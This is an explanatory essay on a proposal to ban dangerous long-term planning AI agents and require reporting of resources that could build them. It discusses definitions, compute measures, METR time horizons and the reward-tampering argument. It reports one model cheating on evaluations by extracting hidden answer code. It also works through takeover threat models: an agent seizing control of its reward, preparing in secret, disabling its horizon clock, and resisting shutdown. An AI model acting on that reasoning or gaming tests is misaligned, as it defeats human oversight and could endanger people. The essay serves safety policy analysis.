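# Requiring developers to report resources that could cheaply produce dangerous long-term planning agents

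## The proposal and the background it needs

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an AI system that makes plans and favours the ones it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Some researchers want governments to ban developers from building the most capable of these agents. To enforce the ban, a government would have to know who is close to being able to build one. The researchers therefore also want governments to require reports from anyone who holds chips, trained models, code or other resources that would let them build a dangerous agent cheaply.

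The proposal comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article published in *Science* on 5 April 2024. The lead author, Michael Cohen, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, also of Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning; and Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, who worked on law and AI at the University of Toronto.

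Cohen and colleagues' central demand is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). They also propose stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and mandatory reporting to keep anyone from developing the agents unlawfully.

A ban is a drastic first step, since regulators usually let a company build a product and then test it. The five authors think testing would fail here, because an agent capable enough to escape human control could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If they are right, a government has to act before the agent exists, when it can only examine the resources needed to build one.

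Some people outside the authors' own circle have taken up the argument. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo calls it compelling but proposes a different rule in *Position* (Osogami, 2025), which would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the call for a ban as a warning to take seriously and advises "great caution" in building agents.

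### Weights, reward and horizon

Every current AI model has a very large list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program sets the weights by giving the model examples, measuring the error in each output, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. In the first and broadest round of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the resulting model imitates human writing. Llama 3.1 405B, from the company Meta, has 405 billion weights. It is called an open-weight model because Meta lets anyone download them. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without paying to repeat the first round.

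Post-training is any training that comes after the first round. One important kind is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts and a scoring rule assigns the outcome a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. For a coding model, the reward might be 1 if the program passes its checks and 0 if it does not. A training environment is a set of tasks together with its scoring rule.

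Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, uses a wider term, "post-training enhancements", which also covers methods that don't change the weights, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. This matters for a reporting rule because a company can add tools to a model without any training run for a regulator to notice.

An RL agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. With a horizon of H steps, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Imagine an agent that runs a factory and can skip maintenance today. Skipping gains 5 units of reward now but causes a breakdown in three weeks that loses 40 units. With a one-day horizon, skipping scores +5, so the agent skips. With a one-month horizon, skipping scores −35, so the agent does the maintenance. The two agents may be equally intelligent. The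 first may even foresee the breakdown, but it ignores the loss because it only counts rewards from the first day.

Cohen has worked on a design that uses this fact. In an interview that the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024, he described an agent that works in a sealed room in separate episodes and pursues only the reward of the current episode. A person who wants to leave the room presses a button to end the episode, and the door opens only after it has ended. Nothing the agent causes in the outside world can therefore add to the reward it is pursuing. Such an agent could be extremely capable without being a long-term planner. Cohen conceded that the seal would make the agent inconvenient for some uses, since it could not interact quickly with the wider economy.

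Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that ordinary chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and that their strength came from imitating human text. He would exempt a pure imitator from the ban however good it became because, he argued, it would only do the kind of thing a human would do. He also granted that retraining an imitator toward another objective might unlock abilities that imitation had left unused. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. By November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it had driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Cohen's 2024 description of chatbots as strong imitators but weak reinforcement learners fits the newer models less well.

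### Counting computation

Inference means running a trained model on an input to compute an output. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Regulators describe a finished model by its FLOP count, which measures the amount of work, and a chip or data centre by its FLOP per second, which measures speed. Readers often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike.

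Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, a rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Osogami rounds this to 4 × 10²⁵.

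A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need more than a thousand years to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need about six weeks. The training compute is the same in both cases, so a limit on total compute and a limit on data centre size would apply to different developers.

Inference compute is the corresponding count for running the model. It is small for one short answer and grows when the model reasons at length or searches through many possible plans before it acts. Osogami argues that much of agents' reasoning ability now comes from computation during inference, so training compute alone may mislead a regulator. He adds that the line between training and inference is blurring, because an agent can find a good sequence of steps by slow search and then train itself to produce the whole sequence at once.

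### Who would have to report

The reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a government specified facts. It applies to anyone who holds a resource that would let them cheaply build a dangerously capable long-term planning agent (LTPA). Every content word in that sentence needs a legal definition, and each definition affects who must report.

A hypothetical start-up has downloaded the open weights of a language model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It owns no chips, so it rents them from a cloud company. Its engineers estimate that $10 million of reinforcement learning would turn the model into an agent that pursues goals over months.

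Whether the start-up must report depends first on how the law defines a long-term planning agent (LTPA). If the definition covers any language model that has gone through reinforcement learning on long tasks, the system the start-up could build is an LTPA. If it covers only programs with an explicit planning procedure, the system may not qualify, in which case the start-up has nothing to report.

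In a passage that Osogami quotes, the 2024 article calls systems "dangerously capable" if they were trained with enough resources that they might have the dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has seen them. Osogami points out that the article does not specify how much is enough. If a legislature sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, the downloaded model already exceeds it. If the legislature chooses 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the start-up would need another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold. That is 1.5 times the compute used in the original training, and ten million dollars may no longer cover it.

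Whether the start-up must report depends on what counts as a "resource". If only chips count, the cloud company must report but the start-up need not. The start-up must report if weights count, as must everyone else who downloaded the same files. A "covered resource" is one that falls within the rule.

"Cheaply" refers to what the holder must still spend to turn the resource into a dangerously capable LTPA. The rule would cover the start-up if the ceiling on this further cost were fifty million dollars, but not if it were one million. The further cost also depends on the answers to the other questions, as the move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ showed, so a legislature cannot settle the four terms one at a time.

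Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a ban would catch some harmless systems, and that he was not optimistic about drawing an extremely tight boundary around the dangerous ones. He said governments could not safely wait for such a boundary. Catching harmless systems is easier to accept with a reporting duty than with a ban, because a company that reports unnecessarily loses some staff time and secrecy, while a company wrongly covered by a ban loses its product.

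### How reporting differs from other rules

A reporting duty requires a developer to give a government certain facts but allows the developer to carry on. Under a licensing rule, the developer must wait for a government's permission. A ban prohibits the activity for everyone, whatever they disclose. In an audit, someone else examines the developer's systems or records and judges whether its statements are true. A public transparency rule requires the developer to publish information, so it cannot easily cover trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

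The case for reporting starts with the information developers hold. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues note that managing the risks of the most advanced systems takes current and reliable information, which the organisations that build and deploy those systems have. Hadfield co-authored that paper too, and she and Bengio both contributed to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked regulators to require companies to report incidents and register key information about frontier systems and their datasets.

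Licensing would require much more. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for approving frontier AI models, an applicant would estimate how its model will perform, support the estimates with data and arguments, and test the model frequently during training. The regulator would consult the applicant and decide which additional safety measures were appropriate. Bengio now favours something similar. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he said that frontier AI needs licences, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do. He also called on developers to report all security incidents and to show independent experts that a system is safe to train before they train it.

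The 2024 proposal combines a ban with reporting. Reporting would not stop anyone by itself, but it would help the government identify who might be breaking the ban. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the core of the plan was the ban, including its legal definition and proxy measures of capability, and that the rest was meant to make the ban more enforceable. Asked about smaller steps in case the full plan proved politically impossible, he named export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests, required by law if necessary.

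### What the authors left open

In 2024 the five authors did not think any existing system threatened human survival, and they found it hard to predict when one would. When asked that September how much training compute a system could use without posing a real risk, Cohen said "10 to the 20 something" FLOP, then "maybe 10 to the 30 something", and added that people would find out over the next few years. He also told the Center for AI Policy that the rules should loosen once researchers learn how to build long-term planning agents safely, and that the idea might need more careful academic study before any legislature passed a law that could be sufficient.

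According to the proposal, the job would also need further institutions. For instance, reports are of little use to an office that cannot understand them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that a government set aside resources to protect, analyse and respond to the information.

Agents have since become much more capable. Citing an update by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. They were weaker at work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

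The working week measures how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure is how long a human expert would need for the task, not how long an agent can act on its own. A week on this scale therefore does not directly measure an agent's planning horizon.

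## What counts as a long-term planning agent

The *Science* article defines a long-term planning agent (LTPA) as an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Software must meet every part of this definition to count as an LTPA. Jakub Kraus read out the definition when he interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy.

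### The parts of the definition

The phrase "designed to produce plans" excludes software that responds to each input separately. For example, a spam filter sorts one message at a time, and a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees without predicting how warm the room will be at noon. But the word "algorithm" covers any program, including one written by hand and one that uses a trained model as a component.

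The program must also prefer some plans to others because of what it expects them to achieve. A language model that has only learned to predict text will write a ten-step business plan on request, because documents that open with such a request usually continue with a plan. It picks each word for its likelihood and never compares how much money different plans would make. A planner does make that comparison. If G is a measure of success at the goal up to time H, a planner prefers A to B when

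E[G | A] > E[G | B],

meaning that the success it expects from carrying out A is greater than the success it expects from B.

"A given goal" means that the program has a standard for ranking outcomes. A climate simulation projects decades ahead but does not rank outcomes, so it is not an LTPA. The standard could be a formula in the code, an instruction from a user or a reward. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that reinforcement learning (RL) agents with long horizons were "the central example in current research", and those agents learn their goal from reward. The definition does not mention a training method because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, LTPAs in general have an incentive to thwart human control, including those that are not RL agents.

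The definition does not specify how far ahead an agent must plan to count as long-term. It clearly excludes an agent that ignores everything after today, like the factory agent that skipped maintenance, and clearly includes one that maximises profit over ten years. Most of the difficult cases fall between those two.

### Imitators, chatbots and myopic agents

Kraus suggested to Cohen that predicting human text well might take more knowledge than any human has. Cohen agreed, and said that a network that imitates essayists might do enormous calculations to guess the next word slightly better, but its essay would advance any particular goal about as well as a person's essay would.

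That is a reason to think imitators are no more competent than people, but their output can still contain plans. A faithful imitation of a general would draw up campaigns. Cohen welcomed the idea of imitators supervising other imitators because the result would resemble a human organisation, and human organisations pursue goals for decades. A pure imitator still falls outside the definition because its developer trained it only to match human text, regardless of whether any plan would succeed.

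Companies turn an imitator into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's replies, and training makes the kind they favour more likely. If each judgement covers a single reply, the training doesn't reward the model for steering a user toward some result next month. A chatbot tuned only lightly in this way has approval as a goal of sorts, but its horizon is very short, so it isn't an LTPA either.

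Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and weak RL, and the RL part has since grown. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described large scale-ups in RL that had come with somewhat faster progress on software tasks but no very large jumps. Bengio, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, pointed to the jump in test results with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. He also saw a "huge commercial incentive" to go further, because replacing some human jobs takes longer-term planning. By March 2026, Cohen was warning in the abstract of *The loss of control of AI* (2026) that AI companies might be heading toward agents with an incentive to secure control of their own reward. Current frontier models are still hybrids, and the definition sets no threshold for how much RL turns an imitator into an LTPA.

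Myopic agents are a different kind of exception, since they can be strong reinforcement learners and excellent planners. Cohen's sealed-room agent, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI, is one of them. An episode runs like this:

1. A person sits in a sealed room with the agent, and an episode begins.
2. The two talk, and the agent collects rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.
3. The agent chooses whatever it expects to maximise the total for this episode, r₁ + … + rₘ, where m is the episode's last step.
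4. When the person wants to leave, they press a button, which ends the episode. No later reward can enter the total.
5. The door opens, and the person carries what they have learned into the world.

The design depends on the episode ending before the door opens. Suppose the agent could persuade the person to buy it more computers. If the door opened during the episode, those computers might raise the agent's remaining rewards, giving it a reason to manipulate the person. Because the episode has already ended, the purchase adds nothing to the agent's total reward. Cohen argued that the agent might fully understand how its words would change the outside world and still have no incentive to change it.

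Short episodes would not achieve this without the sealed room. An agent with internet access and one-day episodes could still send messages, hire people or tamper with its own reward. The LTPA definition refers only to time, so it doesn't account for whether an agent is sealed. It would probably include a sealed agent with year-long episodes but might exclude an unsealed agent with one-day episodes, even though the unsealed agent has far more opportunity to do harm.

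### Five hard cases

A chess engine searches through sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the first move of the best sequence. It plans, compares plans and has a goal. Its horizon depends on the unit of measurement. A sixty-move game takes a few hours at a table and can take many months by post, yet the engine does the same kind of calculation in both. If the law measured the horizon in time, the engine would be an LTPA only when it played by post, which would make no sense as a legal rule. It might always be an LTPA if the law counted moves instead. The definition doesn't resolve this, but the answer matters little. A program that can only move chess pieces has no means of escaping human control, so it should fail the separate test of being dangerously capable. It could wrongly pass that test if a legislature measured capability only by training compute and someone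 used an enormous amount of compute on chess.

A car's route planner produces plans and prefers the one with the earliest arrival. Its horizon is a single journey, so it is not a long-term planning agent. If a shipping company uses the same algorithm to schedule its fleet for the next two years, the definition covers it. The scheduler is no more dangerous than the car's navigation, since it can only choose among known ports and sea lanes. The definition doesn't consider how wide a range of actions the agent can take or how much of the world it can reason about. Adding "general-purpose", which the EU's AI Act uses for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, would exclude most of these cases.

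Language models are harder to classify. Suppose a company trains one by RL on software tasks that would take a person a day. The model takes hundreds of steps, and the reward depends on whether the finished program passes its checks. Writing a good test early might prevent a failure at the end, so training makes that step more likely because of its distant effect. The code doesn't explicitly list and score plans, but a definition that required this would also exclude many of the long-horizon RL agents that Cohen treats as central. A preference that training has built into the weights must therefore be enough to meet the definition.

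The remaining question is whether the model's planning horizon is long enough. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a day might take the model an hour or two, after which no more reward is available. The definition leaves open whether two hours and several hundred steps is "long". For a reporting duty, it is sensible to treat the model as at least a covered resource, because the company could turn it into an unmistakable LTPA by training it on longer tasks with the same method.

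The same model is easier to classify once someone places it in a program that makes it plan. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which Kolt co-wrote, uses the term "scaffolding" for any method of structuring calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals. Its example is AutoGPT, which takes a high-level goal and has a language model repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Osogami describes programs that split a task into subtasks or search through a tree of possible steps. If such a program generates several plans for a goal months away and keeps the most promising, the algorithm that counts as an LTPA is the program and model together, even if the model would not count by itself.

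This also limits the exemption for pure imitators. The simplest of Osogami's methods is best-of-N sampling, where a program requests N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an imitator writes a brilliant plan once in a thousand tries, exactly as often as people do. With 1,000 requests, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Although each answer imitates a human, the selection does not. If the scoring rule can recognise a brilliant plan, the program will nearly always deliver one, which no human planner does.

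A team of agents might carry out a six-month project in which each agent works for two hours, receives a reward for its own piece, leaves notes and stops. If a coordinating program keeps an overall plan and revises it to serve the project, the team is an LTPA. Without a coordinator, the classification is less clear. Each agent might read the shared notes and choose the next useful piece, so that the project advances although no component compares six-month plans. An engineer who set up the notes for that purpose has arguably designed the whole team to plan. But Osogami points out that agents may also coordinate by chance, or retrieve stored results without knowing that another agent produced them. In that case nobody designed the group, and the definition doesn't settle whether it is an LTPA.

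A regulator might not know that a team of agents exists. An agent can start copies of itself or train other agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A statute would at least have to make clear that it covers the team as a whole as well as the individual agents.

### Task length and the pursuit of a goal

The best-known measure with "horizon" in its name is METR's time horizon, which tracks how difficult a task an agent can finish. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

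P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t = h the formula gives exactly one half. With h = 5 hours and, for illustration, b = 1, the agent has a 20% chance on a 20-hour task. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of an hour and a quarter or less.

The first four rows of the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which applied the method to 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

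| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The same month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.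 In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

In November METR extended its tests in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. The figure of about a working week for the best models comes from this update.

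*METR Time Horizons*, a post written in early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November, since the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reported also equals about tenfold a year.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation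 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tests are a poor guide to ordinary work. He compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. He extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a broader index of capabilities, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, a regulator shouldn't read a laboratory time horizon as the length of job an agent can handle in an office.

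A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent's goal extends, which none of these figures measures. A coding agent might finish in an afternoon a task that would take a person a week. Its METR horizon would be a working week, but its goal would span only the afternoon. Conversely, a short program could manage a pension fund for forty years, choosing each year's mix of shares and bonds to maximise the expected final value, yet be unable to complete even METR's shortest software task.

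The two quantities are still related. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. An agent that can do this has pursued one goal through many dependent steps, and could probably do the same for a longer-term goal if given one. A high METR horizon is therefore good evidence that an LTPA would be dangerously capable, but much weaker evidence that a system is an LTPA at all.

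Even this link may weaken as tasks get longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra observed that a typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to subdivide and wondered whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for work that takes several weeks. If long projects are easier to divide, a team of short-horizon agents could complete a project that none of them could complete alone.

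### Two objections to the definition

Cohen accepts the objection that the definition covers harmless agents. He told the Center for AI Policy that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", and that nobody could validly infer harm from the definition alone. He replied that researchers don't yet know how to make the benign ones, so nobody can reliably separate safe agents from dangerous ones within the class. The capability test also exempts the shipping scheduler and the pension program from reporting.

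This reply was easier to defend in 2024, when few commercial products looked like LTPAs. Companies now train their main models with RL on longer and longer tasks and sell them inside programs that plan. If all of those are LTPAs, the term covers much of the frontier AI industry, and the rule would depend almost entirely on the capability threshold to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

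The other objection concerns the words "designed to". A developer might train a model only to be a helpful programmer and end up with one that plans far ahead. On a literal reading of the definition, the developer could argue that it doesn't cover the model because nobody designed it to plan. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to score well that the task rules prohibited, which shows that the assigned task can be a poor guide to how a model will behave.

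Reading "designed" as "optimised" solves part of the problem. Cohen himself described long-horizon RL agents as "optimized for competence at long-term goals". An inspector can check what a company has optimised for without knowing what its engineers intended, because the length of the training tasks and the timing of the rewards are in the company's code and records. On this reading, the helpful programmer is an LTPA if its rewards depended on results far enough in the future.

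A model might still plan over longer periods than its training rewarded. The records would not reveal this, and the model's written reasoning might not either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on problems that it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The paper puts the model's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, whereas an earlier forecast based on the same tasks was that models would pass only 7 minutes by 2028. The result shows that a model can do a good deal of multi-step reasoning where nobody can read it, though not that this model makes long-term plans internally.

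Chan and colleagues count a system as more agentic the more it pursues distant goals through its own actions, without people stepping in or spelling out the method. Their definition doesn't use the word "designed", so it would cover planning that nobody intended. But it is a matter of degree, so a legislature would have to choose a cut-off, and an official would have to observe the system in action to apply it. An official can apply a "designed to" test before the system exists, which is when the 2024 proposal requires a decision. A statute could use both tests. The training objective would decide who must report before training, and observed behaviour would bring in systems that plan further ahead than their developers expected.

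## Why these agents are singled out: the arguments from reward and from testing

The 2024 proposal singles out long-term planning agents (LTPAs) for two reasons. An agent that maximises reward over a long period would have an incentive to take control of that reward away from people. And if it were capable enough to succeed, nobody could safely test whether it would try.

### How reward could lead to a loss of control

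The argument about incentives predates the proposal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They found that such an agent can never distinguish the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

Cohen explained this with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The developer hopes the agent will learn to improve the world.

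Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't show which explanation is right. The agent can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, the world matters to the agent only as far as it affects the camera.

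From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would want to remove the sheet of paper, so the plan also includes stopping them. Cohen argued that the agent would never have enough security. If more energy could raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would spend the energy, even on a defence against comets. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, concludes that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food, which it could do without being hostile to anyone.

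Cohen argued that editing the memory cell that stores its reward would work for an agent only until somebody noticed and switched the machine off, though it sounds far easier than taking over the world. To collect the maximum reward for good, the agent would also have to prevent anyone from changing the cell back.

The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does.
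2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would bring it high reward.
4. It can afford to test that possibility.
5. Some plan available to it would succeed in taking control from people.

Cohen listed one more on the podcast: a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win.

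### Objections to the assumptions

A program might do valuable work without any hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because training could leave it with good habits. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but he gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds working out what each game rewards. He thinks many economically valuable jobs are like this, so an agent that can't form such hypotheses will be limited in what it can do. This is a good reply, though it makes forming these hypotheses almost part of what "advanced" means, and a government can't use it to predict when agents will reach that level.

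Cohen designed the best counterexample to rational action under uncertainty, a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. For a plan unlike anything tried before, some plausible model will predict disaster, so the agent avoids it. He doubts that anyone would build such an agent by accident, since ordinary progress in reinforcement learning (RL) favours agents that investigate when doing so is worthwhile.

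One alternative is to require all developers to build pessimistic agents. In his March 2026 talk, Cohen listed pessimism, imitation of humans and myopia as possible solutions, but said that they all appear to reduce capability unavoidably. A company that adopted one would fall behind a company that didn't, so he thinks international coordination will be needed. Imitation may also be less safe than he has suggested elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system that only imitates human goals and thinking could still outperform people, because many copies of it can run in parallel and communicate very fast.

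The assumption that an agent will not rule out tampering fails for some agents. A chess program's reward could be explained by the hypothesis "I get reward when I win", or by a much longer one in which the program is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates chess and somebody could interfere with the computer. The short hypothesis is so much simpler that a rational agent would never test the long one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when RL agents have an incentive to tamper and how a better design might remove that incentive.

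One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the developer would need some signal to tell it so, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which still fits all the data. He left open whether developers could add enough such complications to make the tampering explanation too elaborate for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate. He expects this to be hard for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent already has to understand cameras and computers, so the idea that its reward comes through them adds little complexity.

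An agent with many possible actions seems likely to find experiments that sacrifice little reward, though an agent that can only move chess pieces does not. One objection is that people might notice the experiment and shut the agent down, which would lose it a lot of reward. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find a test that sacrifices little. People would have to either miss the test or not mind it. An agent that already understood its own wiring might not need to experiment.

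The remaining question is whether any plan would work. Taking over the world is hard, and large, capable groups of people have tried and failed. Other AI systems might also help prevent it. Cohen doubts that they would help if they were reward maximisers too, because a stronger agent could promise them maximum reward forever in return for doing nothing. When a host proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen compared them to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides so that the balls collide above the hoop each time, until eventually one person slips and the other scores.

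His reply about bribery is weaker than it sounds, because a guard would have to believe that the stronger agent would keep rewarding it after its silence was no longer needed. Still, a government that relied on such doubts would be betting that two machines it doesn't control will keep distrusting each other.

### Why the horizon matters

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 units of reward per step for doing what people ask. It could instead spend 20 steps earning nothing while it tries to seize control of its reward. The attempt has a 0.95 probability of success. If it succeeds, the agent earns 1 unit per step from then on. If it fails, people switch the agent off and it earns nothing more.

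Over a horizon of H steps, compliance earns 0.9H. The attempt earns 0.95 × (H − 20) on average. Seizing the reward therefore pays when

0.95 × (H − 20) > 0.9H,

which simplifies to 0.05H > 19, or H > 380. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent expects 90 units from compliance and 76 from seizing, so it complies. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it expects 900 from compliance and 931 from seizing, so it makes the attempt. As with the two factory agents, only the horizon differs.

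More generally, if complying yields a reward of c per step, and an attempt at seizing takes k steps and succeeds with probability p, then seizing yields more expected reward than complying once the horizon H exceeds pk/(p − c). Security therefore matters as well as the horizon. If better safeguards cut the chance of success from 95% to 91%, the threshold rises from 380 steps to 1,820. At 90% or below, complying yields more at any horizon.

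The 380-step threshold also depends on the agent earning nothing while it prepares. If it could prepare in secret and keep earning 0.9 a step, the threshold would fall to 20 steps. So a legislature can't pick a safe horizon without knowing what the agent could do unobserved.

A short horizon can also fail if the agent breaks the clock that enforces it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to maximise its reward for the next hour. But if the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half, the signal ending the hour would never arrive. The developer would then need to ask how long breaking the clock takes, which might be much less time than seizing power.

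### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

The argument so far assumes that the agent tries to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that RL generally produces such agents. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but usually doesn't become the agent's main goal.

Turner's example is a robot that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button. As the robot works, its network is processing the trash and the bin, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may eventually work out what the button does. But if it cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about pressing buttons, and it would then put away less trash. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason, even when they know how rewarding the drugs would be.

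He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward maximisers. Evolution selected for having descendants, yet most people don't organise their lives around having as many as possible. Cohen replied on the podcast that evolution is slow and can only respond to events that have happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. An RL program with a good model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations before they occur.

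In his main reply, Cohen returns to the video games and argues that an agent that keeps meeting new games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. The agent could interfere with that signal whether or not anyone calls it "reward". He also doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

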